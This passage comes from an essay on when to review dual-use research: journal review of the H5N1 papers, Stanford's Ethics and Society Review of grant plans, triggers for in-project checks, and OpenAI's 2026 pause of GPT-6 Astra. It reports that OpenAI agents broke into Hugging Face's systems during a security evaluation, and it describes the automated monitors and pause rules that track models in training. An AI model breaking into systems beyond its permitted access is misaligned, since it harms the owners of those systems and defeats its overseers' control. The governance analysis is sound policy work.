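The two sides disagreed about whether the mutations in the papers produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne, which is a basic question of fact. The majority thought they did not. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's altered viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as his starting strain, and that his paper would directly enable misuse. All 18 voting members had the finished text and had questioned the authors in person. Evidently, reviewers may well fail to recognize a hazard even at this late stage.

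Fouchier and colleagues argued that withholding the details would achieve little, because they had used published methods and other virologists could work out similar experiments unaided. They had also found laboratories working with H5N1 viruses that might need only one to three more mutations to become airborne, and scientists there could create a dangerous strain by accident if they didn't know what to avoid. Devitt reports that some of Kawaoka's mutations had already appeared in poultry in Egypt and parts of Southeast Asia.

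These are good reasons to tell influenza laboratories and health agencies about the mutations, but weaker reasons to tell everybody. A working system of restricted access would have addressed most of them, and the board said in the same document that the government urgently needed one. The majority's choice seems defensible because, without such a system, keeping the details from a bioterrorist also meant keeping them from a surveillance laboratory in Cairo or Hanoi.

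Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, attacked how the board had reached its decision. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his leaked letter to NIH. (Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) He wrote that the agenda was one-sided, that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that the classified security briefing was close to useless. He thought the board had "kicked the can down the road", and he disclosed that Fouchier had told the meeting about another mutation, not described in the paper, that would raise the same problem again.

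NIH rejected the charges in a reply by Amy Patterson, its associate director for science policy, which CIDRAP News summarises in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda on 21 March and sent no comments, that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered surveillance, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. Outsiders can't judge the briefing because it was classified, so that part of the dispute can't be settled.

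Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports a stronger complaint, that officials had in effect removed the option of redaction and left members to choose between full publication and none. The board's written instructions still told it to consider "to what extent" the information should be communicated, but recommending redaction would have had little effect if no agency would handle a redacted version. The December and March votes were therefore on different questions. The twelve members who preferred full publication to suppression may not all have preferred it to limited access.

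### Which conditions would hold in machine learning?

The hold lasted as long as it did because *Science* and *Nature* controlled when the full papers came out. In machine learning, where preprints come first, a hold would have to begin with the authors or their employer.

The H5N1 researchers also cooperated. Fouchier and colleagues said they disagreed with the board but would respect its advice, though they warned that new research or an outbreak might force them to reconsider. The field's small size and heavy dependence on public money helped. Thirty-nine people could announce a pause in a whole line of research, and NIH and other US agencies promised to observe it too. Machine learning has many more researchers, and plenty of them don't need public funding. Participants in a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025)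 warned that limits on access run counter to the culture of openness in computer science. A company can still withhold its own work, as OpenAI did with the full version of GPT-2, but that doesn't bind its competitors.

There was disagreement over how many people could have repeated the H5N1 experiments. Fouchier's team used a purpose-built laboratory with sealed, negative-pressure cabinets, and repeating the work required live virus, ferrets and considerable skill. Osterholm feared that reckless scientists would repeat the work without the safety equipment. Even so, a reader of the full paper would still have needed to do a good deal of laboratory work.

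In machine learning, the answer depends on what the authors release. A paper about a very large model may be of little use to someone who can't afford to train one, but if the authors also publish the trained model, that person can run it. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the 2025 workshop that there is often no middle ground between giving people access to a biological design system and giving them none, and that makers lose control of a product once anybody has it. A user would still need a laboratory to make whatever the system designed, but a hazard that exists entirely in software has no such barrier.

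Some of what weakened the H5N1 hold would also weaken a hold on machine learning research. The experiments were finished, so the board could no longer ask for a safer design. Fouchier had announced the result in Malta, so other virologists knew the experiment could succeed. The talk did limited damage by the board's standards, because the board wanted the general conclusion published anyway. A machine learning team that describes a result in a talk or a social media post may reveal more, because a capable reader can sometimes rebuild a method from a short description and test it on a computer the same day.

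### The later record, and Imperiale's objection

Journals have seldom blocked a paper on security grounds. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists disputes over the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, another bird flu strain and the synthesis of horsepox, all of which ended in publication. In 2005 the US health department asked a journal not to publish a study of how an attacker might poison the milk supply, but the journal published it anyway. However, the botulinum papers of 2014 came out without key gene sequences, and Musunuri and colleagues mention a journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax over security concerns.

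Few journals were set up to look for such papers. Holtcamp describes a survey of 400 life-sciences journals by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, about 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use".

The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes several journals, set up a committee after the H5N1 dispute to give worrying papers an extra review. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan and a founding member of the NSABB, said at the 2025 workshop that the committee had not rejected any papers over biosafety or biosecurity, though the society had asked authors for changes.

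The committee may have rejected no papers because it is timid, or because papers dangerous enough to reject are rare. Holtcamp cites a check of 734 research registrations at NIH. Reviewers flagged 1.6% as possible dual-use research of concern, but decided after a closer look that none could readily be used to harm the public. If submissions to the society's journals are similar, a competent committee might go for years without rejecting anything. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how many papers the committee examined and what it asked authors to change.

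Imperiale thinks that publication is "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work. He argued that most people who carry out these reviews don't know what the concerns are, and that authors rejected by one journal can try others until one accepts. He would rather train researchers to recognise security problems before they begin work. The NSABB similarly wrote in 2012 that scientists and funders should deal with dual-use issues well before a manuscript is ready.

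The journals held both H5N1 papers for more than three months, until the board itself changed its advice. Imperiale told the workshop that the journals, the authors and NIH had not heeded the board's first recommendation, which needs correcting. They did not carry it out in the end, but that was because it relied on an access system that the government had not built and could not build in time, not because anyone defied the board. This still supports Imperiale's point about lateness, though for a different reason than he gave.

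The changes journals have obtained are mixed evidence for review at publication. Fouchier's revisions explained the benefits of the work and stated plainly that the airborne strain did not kill the ferrets it infected, which made the paper clearer but no harder to misuse. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes this as the usual pattern, in which editors publish in full, ask for more detail about safety precautions, and often add an editorial on the value of the research. The botulinum redaction went further because it kept the sequences out of print.

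Review at publication is therefore not always too late. It can still withhold a specific, separable detail if the editors, the authors and the government all agree before anyone releases it. It can't undo the experiment, and one uncooperative author can defeat it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends that institutions and journals review high-risk manuscripts before submission. It also calls for criteria on when to redact or delay them, which the H5N1 board already needed 14 years earlier.

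## What could a review of the research plan catch?

A review of the research plan can catch a hazard that follows from what a team intends to build, while the team can still easily change course. It will tend to miss unexpected hazards, and it doesn't cover projects whose plans nobody outside the team has to read. The best evidence on how such reviews work in AI comes from Stanford University, where a panel called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has read grant proposals since 2020.

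The ESR considers many kinds of harm to society, including misuse, biased data and lost jobs. It exists to fill a gap left by institutional review boards. Under US rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, note that many boards also decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects.

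### How Stanford ties the review to the grant

The panel works with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. For each risk, they describe the danger, a principle that people in their field should follow to reduce it, and how they will apply that principle in the project. The panel asks for the last part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

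HAI first judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it would like to fund. At least two panel members read each one, including one who knows the field and one who brings a different perspective. They write comments for the researchers and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers don't see the ratings. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most and decides which teams must reply before it will recommend them. Every finalist gets outside readers, whereas an investigator who answers "no" on the federal attestation for life-sciences grants normally hears nothing more.

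HAI does not release the money until the process is complete. The panel can recommend rejection, but HAI makes the final decision. Under Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, any deadlock goes to HAI's leadership. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the panel's exchange with the researchers takes one to two weeks, much less than the 90 days that the new federal policy allows for independent review.

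In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to respond to its comments. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

Ten of the 35 seed-grant teams raised possible misuse (dual use) in their own statements, and panel members raised it as a new issue on eight proposals. On 26 of the 35, panel members raised at least one risk of any kind that the researchers had not mentioned. Outside readers evidently notice risks that a team leaves out, but these figures don't show how many risks both sides missed.

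The panel sometimes accepted weak conditions. One team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and other remote images for sustainability research. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to collect the data needed to train their own. The panel replied that naming the possibility of misuse "does not carry teeth", suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area are already watched, and approved the proposal without asking for a response. Another team, developing a way to sense stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That may influence how others build such devices, but it wouldn't stop an employer from leaving the protections out.

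### Did the review change the research?

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed-grant projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. Among those the panel had asked for a response, the figure was 67%. The sample is small, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so the true share among similar researchers could plausibly be little more than a third.

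In interviews with 16 of the researchers, four could name something they had changed. One of them, who was studying well-being in buildings, was thinking of making privacy the main research question. Another had changed the project's approach to privacy and to dual use. Six more had barely started and expected the review to shape their work later, while five saw no effect on their design. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but the comments concerned data the team had already collected.

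These are all self-reports by people the scheme was funding. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had chosen the grant programme because it included the review. The interviews ended in February 2021, too early to show whether the teams kept their promises. The study is decent evidence that the review makes researchers think about misuse, but it does not show whether any misuse was prevented. One engineer described sitting down with colleagues for two hours, "coming up with bad ways of using this technology", to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel.

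All the survey respondents were willing to go through the process again, though 37% of those the panel had passed immediately would do so only if required. A voluntary version of the scheme would therefore not cover them.

### What has become of the scheme since 2021

The scheme has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals and over \$67 million in research funds, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation signed by the scholars who run the ESR (Stanford HAI, 2024). The letter urges the foundation, a large federal funder, to ask applicants about possible harms as well as benefits and to add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. Stanford HAI's call for 2026 proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, still requires an ESR statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The institute expects to award about 25 grants of up to \$75,000.

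Follow-up looks less developed. In 2021 the founders were arranging for grant holders to report each year on changes that affected their ESR statement. Teams funded under the 2026 call, which offers one-year grants, are asked for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call does not specifically mention the commitments that teams made to the panel, so a team that dropped one might not have to report it.

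The letter reports that motivated misuse arose as a risk in 61% of HAI projects. In the first year, researchers or panel members raised dual use on at most 18 of the 35 seed-grant proposals, or 51%. The increase may reflect the spread of generative AI or a better form, whose instructions now list dual use as a common risk and give an example. The 61% can't be the share of projects that could help someone cause serious harm, because the panel's concerns about misuse include insurers who might use a cancer-diagnosis tool to refuse claims. By comparison, the check of NIH research registrations that Holtcamp cites flagged 1.6% as possible dual-use research of concern. A panel that asks such a broad question needs a way to pick out the few projects that deserve much more attention.

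One project in the letter does look like a serious hazard. A team proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised from the examples in the ESR form that somebody could use it to find poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted more, because the tool would attract malicious users. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the ESR for help.

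The ESR responded by developing a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is probably the one published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024, which Hadly reports includes protocols for stopping a project when its risks outweigh its benefits. So the hazard came up in review before the work began, but neither the team nor the panel knew what to do about it. The letter does not cover what happened to the tool.

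### What a team can still change before it starts

A team that has not started work can still choose another question or test case. The team that built the β-lactamase model could have picked an enzyme with no connection to drug resistance. Its method might still have worked on resistance genes, but the team would not have posted a ready-made tool for improving them.

The team can also decide what data to train the model on. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. Excluding data is easy before training. Afterwards, the only reliable way to remove the data's influence is usually to retrain the model, and few teams will want to repeat an expensive run because a reviewer of the draft asks them to.

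A reviewer who suggests excluding data should also raise the drawbacks and limits of doing so. A model trained without the genomes of human viruses will probably be less useful to people who design vaccines against those viruses. And if the developers publish the model's weights, somebody else can continue the training on the missing genomes, many of which are in public databases. That takes skill and processor time, so exclusion makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. Exclusion would protect more if the developers kept the weights private and let people use the model through a controlled service.

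The terms of release are part of the plan too. Applicants often promise a funder a public dataset, open code or a downloadable model. A team that has made such a promise, perhaps to partners as well, will find it awkward to withhold the product later. A reviewer of the plan can ask the team to promise something narrower, such as a paper and supervised access. The ESR's instructions give another example of what a team can commit to at this stage, a sensing algorithm that runs on the user's device and keeps all the data there. A reviewer of the finished draft can still object to releasing the software, but can hardly ask the team to rebuild it.

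Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that because AI is difficult to govern, it is essential to develop measures that take effect early in the research process. This is persuasive for anything that people can copy. But the difficulty of acting later does not show that early review will work, because reviewers must also be able to recognise a hazard from a plan.

### Can anyone recognise a hazard in a plan?

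A reviewer doesn't have to predict the result if the intended product is in the plan. An airborne H5N1 virus was listed in the Dutch permit for Fouchier's work four years before the papers existed, and the toxicity team could see the danger in its tool before building it. But plans are vague, particularly for general methods, and results surprise the researchers who planned the work. Hazards that only appear later need a check during the project.

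A reviewer can also approve a plan with conditions. At the 2025 National Academies workshop on computational biology, Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University suggested framing risk assessments as if-then statements, because information that seems harmless today may become dangerous as other tools improve. A panel could let a team train a protein model but require the team to return for another review before release if the model is good at designing toxins. This covers some hazards that emerge after approval, but only those that someone anticipated.

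What a review of the research plan can catch depends heavily on what the application form asks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which a British research council asked nanoscience applicants to list the potential environmental, health and societal impacts of their work. Very few mentioned environmental impacts, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

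The toxicity team, by contrast, had worked examples to refer to. The comparison is loose because the fields differ, but it suggests that a blank box headed "risks" would catch little. ESR applicants also asked for more guidance. One engineer complained that the prompt amounted to "what do you think is wrong?" and wanted specific questions instead.

Funders may also know less than the people they fund. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that funds and builds biological AI models, made this point at the workshop and thought funders could do more by giving researchers the tools and training to assess their own risks. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore doubted that government funders would have the motivation or expertise to write guidance on their own. In one ESR case, the panel asked a team studying sea level how it would share its findings with indigenous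 communities near the ice. The researchers explained that being close to an ice sheet does not affect sea level in the way the panel had assumed, and the panel accepted this.

But researchers who know their work well may not know how others could misuse it. Michael Imperiale told the workshop that researchers tend to be optimistic about their work's value and are often unaware of its risks. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. The 26 ESR proposals on which panel members found something new also suggest that researchers can overlook risks. It is probably best for researchers to describe what the product could do and for outsiders to ask who else might want it.

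The outsiders also need expertise in the relevant hazards. The first ESR panel drew on philosophy, sociology, medicine, computer science and several other departments. Its members' listed interests included robotics, medical ethics and the history of technology, but not biological weapons or computer security. Such a panel is well placed to notice that an employer might abuse a stress sensor, but it may not notice that a protein model could help someone evade a vaccine unless it can call in a specialist.

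Applicants also have a motive to keep quiet about harms, because funders usually ask about public benefit, as Prunkl and colleagues observe. The ESR reduces this problem by asking about risks directly and rejecting proposals only as a last resort, but an applicant seeking \$75,000 in funding still has reason to describe a risk as manageable.

### The burden on harmless work

Every applicant has to write the statement, even though most proposals are harmless. The ESR keeps this burden fairly low. None of the researchers interviewed thought a page was too much, and 25 of the 35 seed-grant teams did not have to reply to the panel. The extra one or two weeks also matter less because applicants are already waiting for a funding decision. For the 2026 grants, HAI set a deadline of 18 August and promised an answer in November.

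Not everyone found the process worthwhile. One researcher who went through several rounds of review said the last one felt "a little bit like busy work" because the questions would not change the design. Some engineers worried that a panel that could reject proposals would discourage research on important but uncomfortable questions. One argued that concern about the outcome of a line of research can be a reason to pursue it.

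The burden on reviewers would grow faster than the burden on applicants. With two readers each, the 35 seed-grant proposals already required 70 readings. Bernstein and colleagues expect that 100 or 400 proposals would overwhelm a faculty panel. They suggest that staff or junior researchers read the proposals first, which they think could halve the number that professors see. This seems sensible, but a dangerous project with a bland title could never reach the professors if the first readers don't recognise the hazard.

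Bernstein and colleagues also argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can still pursue a project with other money. That is fair to the researchers, but it means that anyone who dislikes the panel's conditions can avoid them by using other funding, and a good deal of machine learning research needs no grant at all.

### Computing time and company approval as substitutes

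Review could be a condition of receiving computing time instead of grant funding, since everyone who trains a model needs computing time. Universities and national laboratories that allocate time on their machines already ask many applicants what they want it for. They could add a page like the ESR's and withhold time until someone had reviewed the answer. This review would happen before the training run, when the team can still change the data, and would cover people who have no grant for the project.

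A reviewer can learn little about a project's hazards from the amount of computing it requests. A small model trained on the wrong data may be more dangerous than a huge one that sorts photographs, and adapting an existing model usually takes far less computing than building it. Committees that allocate computing time also tend to look for efficient use of the machine, so they would need different expertise to assess hazards. If a laboratory receives a block of time for a whole year's work, its request need not describe individual projects.

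Researchers who don't want to answer an allocation committee's questions can rent processors from a commercial provider, which sees a customer's account and workload but normally no research plan. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested carried out entire projects on rented machines with \$3,000 of model usage each, an amount that no allocation committee would see. Computing allocation therefore works best as a checkpoint for large academic projects and for proposals that name sensitive biological or chemical data. For other projects, it is a poor substitute for review at the grant stage. Nobody seems to have tested hazard review at the allocation stage, as Stanford has at the grant stage.

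Companies can require a review when a manager assigns staff and processors, even though their researchers may not need outside money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make an ethics review a condition of hiring an intern or filling a permanent post. Tying reviews to hiring is somewhat imprecise, since a new employee may work on several projects and an existing team can start one without hiring anyone. Requiring approval for each large training run would tie the review more closely to the decision to pursue a particular project.

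Some organisations already review their own plans. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on study participants. At the 2025 National Academies workshop, Brase said that Lawrence Livermore was extending its reviews of dangerous pathogen research to computational projects but lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently which data and models to release. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, with help from outside experts, chose to build one framework for managing the risks of all its biological models.

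An internal reviewer can read confidential plans and speak to the engineers, which outsiders rarely can, and the employer can bind the team to whatever release terms it sets. But the reviewer works for an organisation that may lose money or prestige if a project stops, and outsiders cannot tell whether the review was serious. Internal approval could strongly influence the projects it covers, though its quality will vary between employers.

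### Preregistration

Researchers can preregister a study without a grant or an employer. They deposit a time-stamped plan before the study begins, so that readers can later tell the planned analyses from ones added later. Smith and Sandbrink propose that researchers also assess the risk of misuse when they preregister. A registry could ask them to reflect on the risks and direct those who are unsure to an expert, and journals could ask for evidence of the assessment before publishing. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which teams engineer living organisms, already requires a safety and security form.

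The registered report is a more demanding version. A journal sends the introduction and methods to reviewers before the work starts and, if they approve, promises to publish the finished article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results reasonably. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that a biosecurity expert could read the plan alongside the other reviewers, recommend safer methods or, if necessary, advise against the work. Researchers get a promise of publication in return for submitting to review, which a registry alone does not offer. Similarly, Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a research data repository, told the 2025 workshop that researchers could receive academic credit for registering a risk analysis.

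Preregistration suits studies that test a stated hypothesis, as Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge, but much machine learning research is exploratory, like the biology that concerns them. A team may try dozens of designs and write the paper about whichever works, so a plan detailed enough for a hazard reviewer could be out of date within a week. There are proposals to adapt preregistration to exploratory work, but a looser plan would give the reviewer less to examine.

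Another difficulty is that preregistered plans are generally public. Other people can learn what to try from a public plan for a hazardous project, and the security reviewer's comments may explain how to misuse the research. Smith and Sandbrink leave open whether those comments should be published. A registry could keep sensitive plans sealed. The Open Science Framework, which hosts many preregistrations, already allows controlled access to its contents.

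Participants in the 2025 workshop discussed preregistering computational biology and assessing the risks of even the least worrying projects. They did not settle who would run such a system or how it could reach researchers outside institutions. The system would be voluntary for most machine learning authors, who can post a paper on arXiv without registering anything. It is more promising for a narrow group, such as teams that build biological design tools and want to publish in journals, if those journals agree to require it.

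## What could a check during the project catch?

A check during the project can catch a hazard that was not in the plan, such as one arising from a new aim, an added dataset or a surprising test result. It relies on a rule that specifies an event, requires the team to pause when that event occurs, and has a person or committee decide whether the work continues. The federal requirement that pathogen researchers halt and report is one such rule, but it exempts computational work, so most machine learning teams would need a rule from their employer, their funder or themselves.

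### Which events could trigger a review?

| Event | What it may reveal | What the team can still change | When the trigger would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of aim | A new and harmful use for an ordinary tool | Whether to do the new work at all | The team doesn't think the change matters |
| New data source | A sensitive ability the model may acquire | Whether to train on the data | The hazard comes from ordinary data |
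| Much larger training run | Abilities that nobody planned | The timing, size and security of the run | A small model is dangerous |
| Capability test result | A dangerous ability the model already has | Further training, access and release | Nobody runs the test |

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose two triggers for reviewing models trained on biological data. One is a reasonable expectation that the model will have a dangerous ability, such as predicting how a virus could evade immunity. The other is the use of sensitive training data, meaning anything above the lowest of the five tiers in the Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scale for pathogen data. The researchers designed both triggers for use before development begins, but a team can also add a dataset or a new goal halfway through.

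Applying the data trigger takes less judgment than applying the others, because somebody can check a dataset against a list. It also comes early enough for the team to leave the data out. A change of aim is harder to define. Exploratory projects often change direction, so a workable rule would have to specify a few kinds of change, such as a decision to design something harmful to study it.

A test result is better evidence than a forecast, but it comes after training. Agreeing on an if-then condition at the planning stage can make up for some of that delay. In Hanke and colleagues' example, a team promises to limit access to vetted users if its model can predict viable variants of viruses it was not trained on. The team would then have decided when to restrict access before it had a finished model it was eager to publish.

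This trigger works only if somebody runs the test. Testing takes money and expertise, and most developers of biological models work at universities and other research institutions. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. If tests for misuse are nearly as rare, this trigger would seldom stop an academic project.

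### The drug-discovery exercise

The best-known case of a machine learning project changing its aim is at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses machine learning to look for drugs for rare and communicable diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the case began in 2020, when the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how somebody could misuse drug-discovery AI.

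*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes an experiment by Ekins, a company's chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina. To prepare for a talk by Ekins, they used the company's existing software to generate toxic molecules. "The thought had never previously struck us," the researchers wrote. They left the software running overnight on a 2015 Mac, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

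Scientific American reports that the result made both men wonder whether they had already crossed an ethical boundary, and that they decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances. Nobody made any of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The team presented the work at the conference in Switzerland in 2021. They withheld the details of their approach from the published paper, though the peer reviewers could see them.

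Experts disagree about how dangerous the result was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the team that runs the conference, describes the case as a wake-up call but points out that older chemical weapons would be easier to make than new ones. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, says the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that the resulting molecules were toxic. The main concern for hazard review is how easy this was. Two well-meaning people did it in one night, and nobody else had to approve it.

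### Which checkpoint could have seen it?

No funder would have read a proposal for this exercise, because it was preparation for a talk. NIH grants had supported the company's machine learning software, as the paper acknowledges, so a grant reviewer could have asked how someone might misuse a tool that predicts toxicity. But that reviewer would have seen a drug-discovery project, and the company itself had not yet thought of any other use.

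A rule requiring review when a project's aim changes would have had the best chance of stopping the run, because the researchers knew what they were about to do and could have waited a week for an answer. None of the other triggers would have stopped it. The team used public data, and the Biosecurity Data Levels cover pathogens rather than chemicals. The team's old desktop computer was far below any plausible threshold for a large training run. A test result would have come only after the run had generated the 40,000 molecules.

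A review could still have helped at that point. Narrowing down the list would have made it more useful to an attacker, and the researchers chose to stop before doing so. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that their ethical intuition was "exactly right". But they were relying only on intuition, and a less scrupulous team could have continued.

The conference organisers came closest to carrying out a review. Brackmann and colleagues write that the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to rethink their work, but in this case it also prompted the researchers to generate the molecules. Organisers who ask speakers about misuse could reduce this risk by offering to discuss any demonstration before the speaker runs it.

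According to Ekins, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that hosts the conference, approved the paper before submission, and the editor and reviewers made further cuts after the team had already censored itself. Publication took five months. These checks limited what readers could learn, but they came too late to affect whether the team ran the software. Ekins now argues for assessing the benefits and risks before such work starts, including whether anyone should do it at all.

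### Computational reviews at Lawrence Livermore

Lawrence Livermore, the US government laboratory that is extending its pathogen reviews to computational projects, does computational work that includes designing antibodies for military use. Jim Brase told the National Academies workshop that most of the laboratory's projects combine computation with experiments. This should help the reviews cover more models, since a project that must be reviewed for its laboratory work can have its models examined at the same time.

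Brase finds that staff lack tools and policies for decisions about releasing data and models, which they make daily, often with other agencies, companies or universities. He finds clear rules for conducting research safely, but less clear rules for sharing the results. A reviewer at Livermore can therefore rely on established procedures when an experiment looks unsafe, but has much less guidance when a trained model does.

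Brase's account shows that a large institution can add computational work to an existing review system, but not how often those reviews have changed a project.

### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

In a clearer example of a developer stopping work midway, OpenAI paused part of its work on the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of a test result. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, states that evaluations over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" capability.

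OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold called Critical. A model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

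OpenAI acted on a suspicion that Astra met the threshold, which it confirmed 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). If it had waited for confirmation, the work would have continued under the weaker controls for most of August.

A separate incident in July had already led to a broader pause. During a security evaluation that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer while it continued with smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

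OpenAI has also set up a much faster trigger. Automated monitors track what its models do during training and testing, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model appears to have broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

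These pauses show that a developer can have a lot of power to intervene in the middle of a project. OpenAI controlled the computers and the model, so it could stop one workload and let another continue. But it wanted to know whether its systems could contain the model, whether the model would stay within its instructions, and whether attackers could misuse it, while a reviewer of a paper asks what a reader could do with the information. Researchers could therefore follow all of OpenAI's new controls and still write a paper that taught outsiders how to build a dangerous model.

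Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news, but relied on what the company told it. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the work could resume. According to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, head of the research group Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra earlier, after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later wrote that its two-week pause had covered some Astra training. Its posts do not give the pause's start date, so it is hard to judge how far this answers his criticism.

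### How an in-project check can fail

Most companies and universities don't monitor their researchers' models as closely as OpenAI now does, so the check depends on the researchers to report the event. Hanke and colleagues warn that scientists may not flag their own models if a review would take up resources or endanger future funding. Honest researchers may also not realize they have something to report. The drug-discovery team would not have realized it before 2020. Brackmann and colleagues consider this lack of awareness a bigger problem than bad intentions.

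Colleagues could report hazardous work instead. King's College London reports that the drug-discovery researchers proposed a hotline to the authorities for anyone who learns of work on toxic molecules without a therapeutic purpose. This would add a check by someone else, but only on projects with more than one or two people. An institution could also log requests for sensitive data or large amounts of computing, which would catch some projects without relying on anyone's honesty.

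How sensitive the trigger is matters as much as who reports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 projects are hazardous and that each review pauses a project for a week. A sensitive trigger pauses nine hazardous projects and 300 harmless ones, causing 309 weeks of delay. A less sensitive trigger pauses three hazardous projects and ten harmless ones, causing only 13 weeks of delay, but it misses seven hazardous projects. The sensitive trigger is worth having if the hazards are grave and reviews do take only a week. If reviews take three months, researchers will have a strong reason to avoid them.

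Hanke and colleagues want selective triggers and quick reviews because most biological models pose no substantial risk. They also concede that experts may interpret "reasonably anticipated" differently. They suggest at least two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymised register of past decisions, which would show where reviewers disagree and whether the trigger needs adjusting.

Small projects may finish before anyone else hears about them. A committee with a fixed schedule would have missed the drug-discovery run. Even OpenAI's procedure, which allows up to half an hour for the alert and another half hour for the decision, would have let the software run for about an hour. At a steady rate, the software would have generated more than 6,000 molecules by then. For short projects, the researcher has to ask before starting the new work, and somebody has to be available to answer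 within a day or so.

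## What could a review of the finished draft catch before it is posted?

A review of the finished draft can catch a hazard in the results, and it is the last review that can keep those results private. It can also cover projects that end too quickly for anyone to interrupt, such as the overnight drug-discovery run, if the researchers want to publish a paper.

### What a draft adds to a plan

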